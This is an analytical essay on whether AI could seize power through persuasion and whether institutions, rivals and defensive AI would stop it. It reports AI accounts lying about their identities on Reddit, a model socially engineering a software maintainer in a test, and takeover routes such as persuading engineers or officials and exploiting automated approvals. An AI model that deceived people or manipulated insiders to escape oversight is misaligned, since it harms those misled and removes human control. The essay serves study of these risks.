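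According to CBS News, cited by Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one such effort replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. A vendor quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) said that 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It said its 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The vendor has a product to sell, but its higher reply rate could also come from texting friendlier voters.

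These rates limit what even a superb persuader could achieve. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the 1.7% response, 1,700 people reply and between 170 and 340 of them have a long conversation. Suppose each long conversation moves a person by 13 points, about what AI achieved against the debaters, and one point equals one percentage point of support. The campaign would gain between 22 and 44 votes. Even if the AI converted everyone who replied, the campaign would gain only 1,700.

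People ignore most campaign texts whoever writes them, so a low response rate is not a particular failing of AI. Election results can't settle whether AI sways voters either. Wisconsin Public Radio reported on an AI assistant that texted voters to help Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in the state's 2026 Supreme Court race. Taylor won, but the race was so lopsided that the assistant probably had little to do with it. Taylor's victory doesn't prove that AI texts work, just as the Republicans' defeat doesn't prove that AI ads fail.

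### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments can lie and need not admit that they are using AI, but the first influence operations that OpenAI reported still spread little. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The top score is for operations that provoke a government response or call for violence. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because they were getting no replies from other people.

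This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first report came out in May 2024, before most of the models in the debater study existed. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and one that passed for ordinary conversation would be the hardest to catch. The operators also used AI mostly to produce posts and comments, but experiments have found conversation more persuasive than single messages.

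Tadepalli's more recent example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an anonymous account with a stock one-liner ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether such accounts change minds.

### Attention and trust

Tadepalli argues that the gap exists because experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have agreed to give their attention to a long conversation. They probably don't hold their views very strongly, or they would be less willing to take part. They also treat the AI as trustworthy by default. Outside experiments, a door-to-door canvasser has to get a conversation started before skill at arguing matters.

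Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade between about 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but modest, given that the technology makes the conversation itself almost free. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people's attention.

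Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* predicts that extra AI content will make little difference during an election because people already get more messages than they can take in. AI content might matter more on subjects people hear very little about, though even there it's unclear why it would work better than any other kind.

Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that people on both the left and the right distrust AI, but that a video can affect viewers emotionally even when they know it is fake. A campaign could benefit from that effect, but an AI trying to get people to follow its advice would need them to believe what it says.

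Scarce attention explains the texting results well, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week study, people used the chatbot regularly, and its passing remarks still barely changed their views.

### A secret test on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can mark any reply that changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there that used GPT-4o, and their test became public in April 2025. Linch reports that these accounts were at the 98th percentile of the forum's users by how often they changed people's minds. In an earlier test, OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and placed the model at about the 78th percentile.

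The AI accounts lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, since an AI trying to take power would probably lie too. Lying also let the accounts cite personal experience, which is persuasive and which an honest AI doesn't have.

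The result is hard to check. Reddit threatened legal action and the university said it would not publish the findings, according to Asimov Addendum's *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025). The researchers' summary is also no longer online.

If the result is right, it fits the attention explanation. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has chosen the subject, wants to read arguments about it and has promised to keep an open mind. The test shows that AI can persuade strangers who don't know they are in an experiment, provided they have asked to be persuaded. It doesn't show whether they kept their new opinions or acted on them.

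### Attachment and delusion

Long relationships with chatbots are very different from a single campaign text. The 2025 protests over the loss of GPT-4o showed that some users had become attached to a model, but not how many. In October 2025, OpenAI roughly estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

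The first share is 150 times the one in 100,000 people who might do an AI a serious favour in the hypothetical case in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. But a person can be attached to a chatbot without being willing to make sacrifices or take risks for it. We can't tell from the second figure how many people a chatbot made ill, since some of the people counted would have had the same symptoms anyway.

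Some people have acted on such beliefs. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. The chatbot was far less capable than today's models. Because Chail was mentally ill and brought the idea to the chatbot himself, the case shows that an AI can encourage a dangerous plan but doesn't show that it can give one to a healthy person.

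The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, states that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and dangerous behaviour. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen, who works at AISI, mentions reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs, but calls the understanding of causal links "still quite immature". For now these cases are anecdotes, and nobody knows how often a chatbot was the decisive cause.

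AISI has studied attachment in a controlled trial led by Hannah Kirk, in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and varied how much people used the models. Controlling both let the researchers tell what the models' behaviour caused, which isn't possible from reports of individual cases.

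Over the month, people sought more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Gausen reports that emotional conversations improved their mood at first but had no lasting benefit. People became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately, rather than those that pushed hard for closeness. Gausen warns that developers who train models on what users like in the short term may accidentally make them seek relationships.

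The trial found that an AI may keep people's attention even when they enjoy it less, which matters for takeover. But it measured attachment and well-being, and we still don't know how many attached users would break a rule or take a risk because the AI asked them to.

### Linch's ranking

Linch weighed both kinds of evidence in October 2026 and proposed four rough levels of persuasive ability, from lowest to highest: the average person, the average professional (such as a salesperson or diplomat doing their own job), the best humans (such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person), and clearly better than any human. Linch places current AI between the average person and the average professional.

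Linch's broad definition of persuasion partly explains how this fits with AI's victories over canvassers and world-champion debaters. The definition also covers holding the attention of a mass audience and even founding ideologies, so success at typed debate is only a small part of it. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to a limited set of experiments, though with moderate uncertainty.

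This method's weakness is that AI may have had little effect because few people have seriously tried to use it. In the midterms, campaigns spent far more effort on AI-made videos than on AI conversations, even though AI has beaten human experts in conversation. Linch acknowledges that both experiments and ordinary use may fail to show everything the latest models can do, and the difference between the Reddit test and OpenAI's own ratings is a sign of this.

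If current systems lack some skill that persuasion in ordinary life requires, they will stay weak persuaders until somebody builds better ones. If they mainly lack access to people's attention, their influence could grow quickly as people consult them about more decisions, even if the models don't improve. The texting figures and the Reddit test favour the explanation that they lack access, while the eight-week chatbot study is some evidence that they lack skill.

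### One well-placed person

An AI trying to take power might only need to persuade one engineer to copy a file, or one official to sign an order, rather than win over the public. Tadepalli's evidence, however, concerns open attempts to sway voters and social media users, and explicitly excludes cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

Criminals have already used AI to trick individuals into handing over large sums. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but the call removed the doubt. Humans planned the fraud, and it worked because the employee trusted the executives being imitated, not because the fakes argued brilliantly. A phone call to one of the real executives would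 probably have stopped it.

An AI can also try to deceive people without a human directing each step. In December 2026, AISI described a model that used social engineering on a software maintainer during a test. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, and a single maintainer may be responsible for code that runs on millions of computers. One incident in a test isn't enough to estimate how often models would do this or how often people would fall for it, but it shows that a model may try to reach its goal through a person.

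Human attackers have gained control over widely used software by winning a maintainer's trust. From 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden way into computers that used the program. An engineer named Andres Freund discovered it within weeks, after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

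The attackers spent more than two years on this, mostly doing good work. An AI could keep up many such relationships at once, and a maintainer who badly needs help is glad to give it attention. Gaining trust got the attackers past the first check, but anyone else who used the software could still notice a problem. Someone with no reason to suspect Jia Tan looked into a small oddity, and the attack failed before it had done much damage.

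Chatbots can also sway well-placed people. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was a conscious person. He found it a lawyer and published their conversations, and Google dismissed him within weeks. LaMDA was much weaker than today's models, and nobody has shown that it was trying to recruit him. Lemoine acted openly on its behalf, and Google simply took away his access.

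If OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to an AI company's 2,000 engineers, three of them would show signs of emotional attachment in a given week. Those three might well lack useful access, and engineers may be less prone to attachment than the average user. An AI that could find out which engineers were both attached and had useful access would have a much better chance than one that had to guess.

AISI's work suggests that AI is good at this kind of discovery. In one study, 16,000 people played games in which they had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen describes the AI systems as superhuman at getting secrets out of participants. These were only games, and a person guarding a password at work has more to lose. Still, an AI that can draw out secrets could learn whom to approach and some of the hidden knowledge that Ball considers an obstacle to takeover.

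The failed mass campaigns are therefore strong evidence against a plan in which an AI floods the public with messages until people support it. They are much weaker evidence against an AI that officials already consult, because it has the attention the campaigns could not get. But there is also little evidence that an AI could exploit this position. The cases above involve money, access to software and one engineer's convictions, and in none of them did an AI persuade someone to hand over control of an institution. Such a case would be much harder to discover than a failed advertising campaign, because the official might never realise what had happened.

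## How far beyond human ability could persuasion go?

Persuading an official to hand over control of an institution is much harder than changing a stranger's rating of a policy. Whether greater intelligence would be enough for an AI to do it depends on how much more persuasive an AI could be than the best human persuaders. The possibilities range from an AI that people can easily ignore to one that could make anybody do anything.

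| Level | What the AI could do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade less well than a friend or a good salesman | People refuse it things they would do for someone they know |
| Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at a local car dealership | It sells as much as such people do, to ordinary customers |
| Charismatic leader | Give some people a new purpose in life, as the most persuasive people in history did | People who were not looking for a cause give up jobs, money or safety for one it proposed |
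| Charismatic leader to millions, one at a time | Do this in private conversations, with different arguments for each person | Large groups act together after separate conversations, in numbers no mass campaign could reach |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Healthy people repeatedly do what they had firmly refused to do, and can't explain why |
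| Control of any behaviour | Produce any action the body is capable of | The right sound or sentence makes anyone perform a chosen movement |

Superhuman persuasion begins at the fourth level. The evidence for the second level is fairly good, at least in typed conversation, where AI now beats champion debaters.

Linch rates AI's persuasive ability higher in experiments than in ordinary life. In experiments, Linch places it between professionals and the best humans, and thinks most researchers in the field would rate it higher still. No experiment has tested the third level, because researchers can't ethically try to persuade participants to give up their jobs for a machine's cause.

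### Ten words and a locked box

Bryan Caplan is confident that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. This is convincing for the top level of the scale but less so for the others. Ten words is very few, and suicide is among the things people resist most. An AI seeking power could talk to someone for months and ask only for a password or a signature.

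The strongest reason to rule out the top level is that words carry so little information. Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, so an hour of talk carries about 140,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. To make someone take any action it chose, an AI would have to learn how that person's brain was wired and then put it into the right state through speech alone, before chaos in the brain made its predictions wrong. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on chosen neurons, but they first had to put light-sensitive proteins into the animals' brains. A seizure is also a breakdown of normal brain activity, and probably much easier to cause than a planned action.

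People who take the top level seriously point to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that cause an AI to misidentify them. But attackers find these most easily when they have the AI's internal numbers, and nobody can get the equivalent for a person. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected behavioural science to make it possible to control whole populations, but that has not happened.

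A short message can have a large effect if the listener already has a response prepared. Someone who shouts "fire" can empty a theatre, and a blackmailer may need only one sentence. A narrow channel of communication therefore limits which actions an AI could get people to take, but not how serious those actions could be. Hypnosis seems to have similar limits, since it needs a willing and suggestible subject and does not appear to make people do just anything.

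In five games in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person, by text, to let it out. He reported winning three. The players did not publish the transcripts, and the people guarding the "AI" knew that they were talking to Yudkowsky and that nothing dangerous would escape, so the games are weak evidence about what a real guard would do.

Prisons are a better test of the limits of persuasion, because many clever people have strong reason to talk their way out and very few manage it. Those who do usually need time. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in northern New York using tools that a worker in its tailor shop supplied after months of friendship and flirtation. Within about three weeks, police had killed one and caught the other.

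### How people guard against being misled

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to ignore one another, as chimpanzees largely ignore a human who points at something to help them.

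On this account, people first compare what they hear with what they already believe. They mostly reject a message that conflicts with their beliefs, unless it comes with an argument they can check or from a source they consider competent and well-meaning. People who are tired or distracted stop changing their minds rather than becoming gullible. Mercier cites the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners while trying to convert them to communism. Of several thousand American prisoners, only 21 refused to go home.

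Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that people act on from beliefs they merely hold. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents may be too frightened to mention it, while someone who has read that an all-powerful spy agency murders its critics will happily say so in public. Costello and colleagues showed that AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories, but this is weak evidence against Mercier, because most people lose nothing by being wrong about such theories and so have little reason to guard against them. A better test would be whether an AI could get people to act on a false belief when doing so would hurt them.

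Mercier expects AI persuasion to reach its limit not far above the most charismatic humans. One reason is that a complicated case may take a whole book, which few people will read. But Mercier made this prediction in an interview before AI had beaten champion debaters, and admitted to knowing little about language models. Mercier also conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections, which a chatbot can do.

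The account explains why lies from strangers usually fail, but it is less reassuring about an AI that gives good arguments and has earned people's trust. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI may bypass people's usual vigilance. One way it could do so is through signs of effort. Readers reasonably see a careful 600-word reply as a sign of goodwill, because a person who writes one has probably taken some trouble over it, but an AI can write any number of such replies with almost no effort.

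Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that people would learn to trust models less if the models began spreading lies. That should limit an AI that lies often, but it would be less of an obstacle to one that lied only once, after years of honesty.

### A ceiling for perfect reasoners

Economists have worked out how far someone can persuade a listener who reasons perfectly. In a standard example by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor must report the result of the investigation truthfully but can choose how to investigate. Suppose the investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). In those cases, the judge correctly works out that the chance of guilt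 is 50% (0.3/0.6) and convicts.

The prosecutor has told no lies, yet wins twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. No other choice of investigation would win more. If p is the listener's starting probability and t is the higher probability at which the listener will act, the persuader's best possible chance of success is:

P = p/t

Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that putting an AI in charge of the army would be wise, and would need to be 90% sure before agreeing. The AI's chance of persuading the official is then at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, however intelligent it is.

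Real officials don't reason perfectly or know how their advisers select evidence, so an AI could exceed this ceiling by deceiving them. It could also raise p by waiting for a war in which human commanders were failing, or lower t by asking for a trial period. Still, the formula shows why intelligence helps much less in persuading a listener with a firm contrary opinion than in persuading an undecided one.

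### Were the great persuaders great?

If Hitler or Rasputin succeeded mainly because of their circumstances, their success is little evidence of how far skill can go. Most famous leaders rose to power only once or twice, so we rarely see whether they could have done it elsewhere. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian royal family largely because the tsarina believed he could heal her sick son. He failed to win over other members of the elite, some of whom murdered him. Steve Jobs was famous for making people believe what he wanted, but he used this skill mostly to sell computers and phones.

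This argument shows that charisma depends on its audience, but it doesn't show that charisma is worthless. Leaders may need both skill and opportunity, in which case a more skilled persuader could use opportunities that others missed. The best evidence of pure skill would be the same person succeeding repeatedly in different settings, but there are very few historical examples.

In the debater study, the effects of individual human persuaders within a group typically had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points, so someone two standard deviations above the group's average would do only about 1.4 points better than that average. Talent seems to matter little in a short typed conversation. But the AI's average effect was 4 points above the highest estimate for any individual human, so the similarity among humans did not mean they had reached a ceiling.

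That lead came mostly from the number of claims the AI made, and this technique also has a limit. Cutting the AI from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the study's results roughly suggest, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. To gain another ten points, the AI would need more than 500 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every second and a half, which is faster than anyone could read. Going much further would require a different method.

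A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives another reason to expect a low ceiling. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, so evolution has probably made humans good at it. Mathematics has no such history, and the commenter expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion. Evolution would also have made people better at resisting persuasion.

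But evolution worked under limits that an AI does not share. The persuaders it produced had one body and an imperfect memory, and mostly talked to people they knew. Evolution also made humans good at running, yet a person on a bicycle is faster. The argument from evolution is a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily outdo a skilled politician in a room, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so if it held a million conversations and kept a record of each.

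### Bigger models or better training

Larger models have not become much more persuasive when they write a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Their results roughly follow this formula, where E is the effect in percentage points and N is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it:

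E = 5.8 + 1.26 ln(N/38)

A model ten times as large gains only about 2.9 points. Future gains may be even smaller, because larger models seemed to do better mainly by writing coherently and staying on the subject, and the best models already did both perfectly. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages of this kind, but said that models trained to persuade might exceed it. In the debater study, conversations with AI had an average effect of about 13 points. The two figures come from different countries and issues, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also notes that scores from more and less interactive systems are not comparable. Even so, the ceiling for single messages clearly does not apply to persuasion as a whole.

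Training looks more promising than size, since it has already let a small open model match a much larger one. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used the theory behind the prosecutor example to turn records of people persuading one another into practice environments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what works, then made even small models significantly more persuasive in these environments.

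An AI could go further by simulating a particular person, trying thousands of arguments on the simulation and using the best one. But the winning argument might only exploit a mistake in the simulation. To find out, the AI would have to test it on people, who respond slowly. It could measure within minutes whether someone's rating had changed, but it would have to wait ten months to see whether the change lasted that long. An AI also could not directly practise persuading people to hand power to a machine, because nobody has a large set of examples in which people did or did not do so.

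### Many conversations, more channels, longer acquaintance

To reach the fourth level of the scale, an AI only has to match the best human persuaders in a single conversation and hold millions of such conversations towards the same end. Suppose a politician could spend 15 minutes alone with every voter and, without prompting, raise the things that voter cared about most. Many would probably vote for the politician and then interpret the politician's vague public speeches in the most favourable way.

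Two things could weaken this advantage. People may not differ enough for tailoring messages to each person to add much to what campaigns achieve by dividing voters into a hundred or so types. Personal information had only a small effect in experiments, which fits that view. Voters also compare what they are told. A politician who privately promised opposite things to two neighbours would be in trouble as soon as they talked, and an AI's written promises are even easier to share.

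Adding voice and video may make an AI only slightly more persuasive, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point to only a small bonus from video over text. They see more potential in existing relationships. Their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A mother can get her son to send flowers partly because he will see her again and does not want to hurt her. An AI would need to matter to people in a similar way, but users can close the app when it becomes tiresome.

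An AI might also gain a leader's authority without charisma. If it ran a company or a ministry much better than any human could, people might follow it for the results. Honest persuasion of this kind sets a minimum for what an AI could achieve. Arguments that persuasion has a low limit hardly affect this minimum, because people's defences exist to let good advice through.

Together, these arguments make control of any behaviour very unlikely and leave the hypnotic level without real support. They do much less to rule out the fourth level, where an AI would be formidable but many people would still refuse it.

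### Which ability comes first

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. The prediction looks right for typed debate, but it has not yet come true by Linch's broader measure of persuasion.

Linch recently doubted that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. This seems reasonable, because a program can often check whether code works, while success in persuasion is slow and hard to measure. Tadepalli regards persuasion as a rare fuzzy task where we can compare test results with real-world results. The gap between the two so far suggests that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over easily to fuzzy ones.

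If an AI became highly persuasive before robots could replace human workers, it would still need people to run power stations and build chips. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what such an AI would do with power. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of aligning AI was solved, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and only then take over. The essay predicts that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, because they already tend to believe that AI will turn out well and because their models write code that runs almost everywhere. This route would take years, during which people could notice what was happening and the robots might fall behind schedule.

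If automated research came before superhuman persuasion, an AI would need such persuasion less, because it might find other routes to power. It could also use its research ability to become more persuasive, though waiting for human reactions would slow this work more than it would slow work on software.

The order also affects what warning people would get. An AI that depended on persuasion would probably have less capable predecessors that visibly transformed sales, fundraising and elections. An AI with other routes to control might give no such warning, so the weak results of AI campaigning in 2026 would be poor evidence of how close it was to succeeding.

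## Would governments, rivals and other AI systems stop it?

An AI as persuasive as any politician would still have to act through institutions that people run. Ball expects a takeover attempt to run into "too many other systems and procedures with in-built human oversight". Banks require a second signature on a large transfer, parliaments vote on budgets, and courts can overturn what a government has done. Long before anyone worried about AI, people created most of these procedures to stop one another from stealing money or power.

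The strongest form of the objection holds even if officials are neither wise nor public-spirited, because presidents, generals, opposition parties, rival companies and foreign governments all want power for themselves and would lose by letting an AI take it. People also learn quickly from an attack. The hijackers on 11 September 2001 relied on passengers staying in their seats, but passengers on the fourth airliner heard by phone about the planes that had struck the World Trade Center, and fought back. Their plane crashed in a field 77 minutes after the first one had hit its target.

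The AI's opponents would have AI systems of their own and, at the start, nearly all the money, computers and legal authority.

### Capability and power

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose splitting intelligence into "capability and power", meaning what a system can do and how far it can change the world around it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* uses a diagram from the essay to explain the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets.

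Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone believes that, so much of Stalin's ability to achieve his goals must have come from something other than intelligence. The example is worrying as well as reassuring, because it also means that an AI in the right position could do enormous damage without being a genius.

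*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it, which gives people many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone knows how costly the delay has been. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Lawsuits, professional codes and regulators discourage doctors from leaving the decision to AI.

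But not every institution moves as slowly as a hospital. OpenAI's researchers have been quick to hand work to coding agents, and an AI seeking power would presumably start with the organisations that trusted it most. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of an AI that has escaped its owner's control.

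Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. This weakens the argument as a forecast, because institutions may not take the advice.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

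In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, seized Berlin with the help of mutinous troops and declared himself chancellor. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers held a general strike. Kapp controlled the capital's government buildings but could not make the government work, and he gave up after four days.

Davidson and colleagues observe in their report on coups that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. They argue that AI could take over that work, which could let a leader stage a coup even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers: AI workers loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most useful systems.

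This check may weaken suddenly. Suppose a coup needs 500 people to go along with it, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins the plan. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work, the coup needs only 50 people, and the chance rises to about 61%. The country would still have human officers and officials, and might look much as it did before, but it would have lost most of its protection.

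Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power. One reader argued on LessWrong that such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take over, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly use people to control it at the same time. This seems right, since the people best placed to control the AI would be the ones the plotters were trying to bypass.

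Automation weakens approvals too, even if the procedure looks the same. If an AI writes a proposal, another copy checks it and a third summarises it for the minister, the minister's signature adds very little scrutiny. A minister can still refuse a proposal that is obviously against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI's victories over champion debaters don't refute this, because the people it persuaded gave up nothing by changing their minds. But an official who gives up authority gradually may never see a proposal that is obviously against their interests.

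### Giving up control without a fight

Institutions might hand control to AI without anyone defeating them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

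This can happen without any AI planning it. Each company that replaces its staff may have a good reason, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, firms that run on AI can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, and people who no longer earn much have less money to oppose those rules.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) suggests that a gradual handover may be the hardest scenario to stop, and reports that researchers think preparation should start now. One difficulty is that there might never be an attack to resist. Kapp's officials knew on the first morning that someone had overthrown the government, whereas an official in a gradual handover would see only a series of software purchases.

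Oil-rich countries give some idea of what might happen if institutions no longer needed people's work. A government that gets most of its revenue from oil needs little from its taxpayers, and many such governments take little notice of them. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that people could keep control of institutions that didn't need their work if they secured their rights first.

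Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with more and more human jobs involving the management of AI. Both forecasts could be true for a while, because someone can keep the job of approving an AI's work long after losing the ability to judge it. Voters could also stop a handover while they still had power, since a law can bind every company in a country at once, but binding rival countries would be much harder.

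The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that a whole society is going through it. It doesn't fit Bales's definition of takeover, since no AI seizes anything. But the result could be the same if people could no longer overrule the systems that ran their economy and government. A gradual handover would also make takeover much easier for an AI that did want power, because much of what it needed would already be in place.

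### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people could defend themselves much better than takeover stories suggest. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, but objects that only the leading AI seems to benefit from it. In one of the scenario's endings, that AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases, even though the same world is supposed to have cured cancer and ageing by then.

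Buterin guesses that better air filtering and ventilation could make airborne diseases four times less infectious. Telling people immediately that they are infected might reduce transmission a further threefold, and strengthening their immune systems another 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so the measures would reduce this to between 0.7 and 1. An outbreak dies out if the number is below 1. The figures are rough, and the measures might overlap, since quick isolation achieves less where clean air has already prevented most infections.

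Buterin admits that a full-scale biological attack would still be extremely dangerous. But the defences might only have to make success uncertain, because an already powerful AI would then have a reason not to risk an attack. This deterrence would work less well on the desperate AIs Sotala describes, which expect to lose everything if they wait.

Buterin is also more hopeful about computer security than many experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would do great damage at first, but if everyone had one, developers would find the bugs before releasing their software. Buterin proposes countering persuasion by giving people AI assistants loyal to them. A slightly weaker AI might still be able to point out the flaws in a stronger one's argument. Politicians, civil servants and programmers would need such help first, and many of those Buterin has met already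 consult several AIs.

These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must also be unable to disable all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that in the ending Buterin criticises, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. Another commenter adds that AI systems would build the defences, and all the best ones have joined the takeover, so they could leave an important defence unbuilt or build it badly. Tom Davidson, who led the coups report, is more optimistic, because employees of an AI company don't want to die and would have reason to check. Kokotajlo expects some of them to become suspicious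 but doubts that they could convince enough of their colleagues.

They also disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. If AI made research ten times as fast, those six months would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Davidson answers that both an attack and the defences would need physical equipment that takes years to build, so six months might not matter much. How much the lead matters depends on the kind of attack, because a hacker can use a newly discovered flaw the same day, while an attack that needs new factories would take years.

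Yudkowsky objects that people seldom build defences in advance. He asks why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI, nobody had a system ready to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. This is a fair criticism of relying on markets to provide defences in time, but it does not show that such defences would fail if built.

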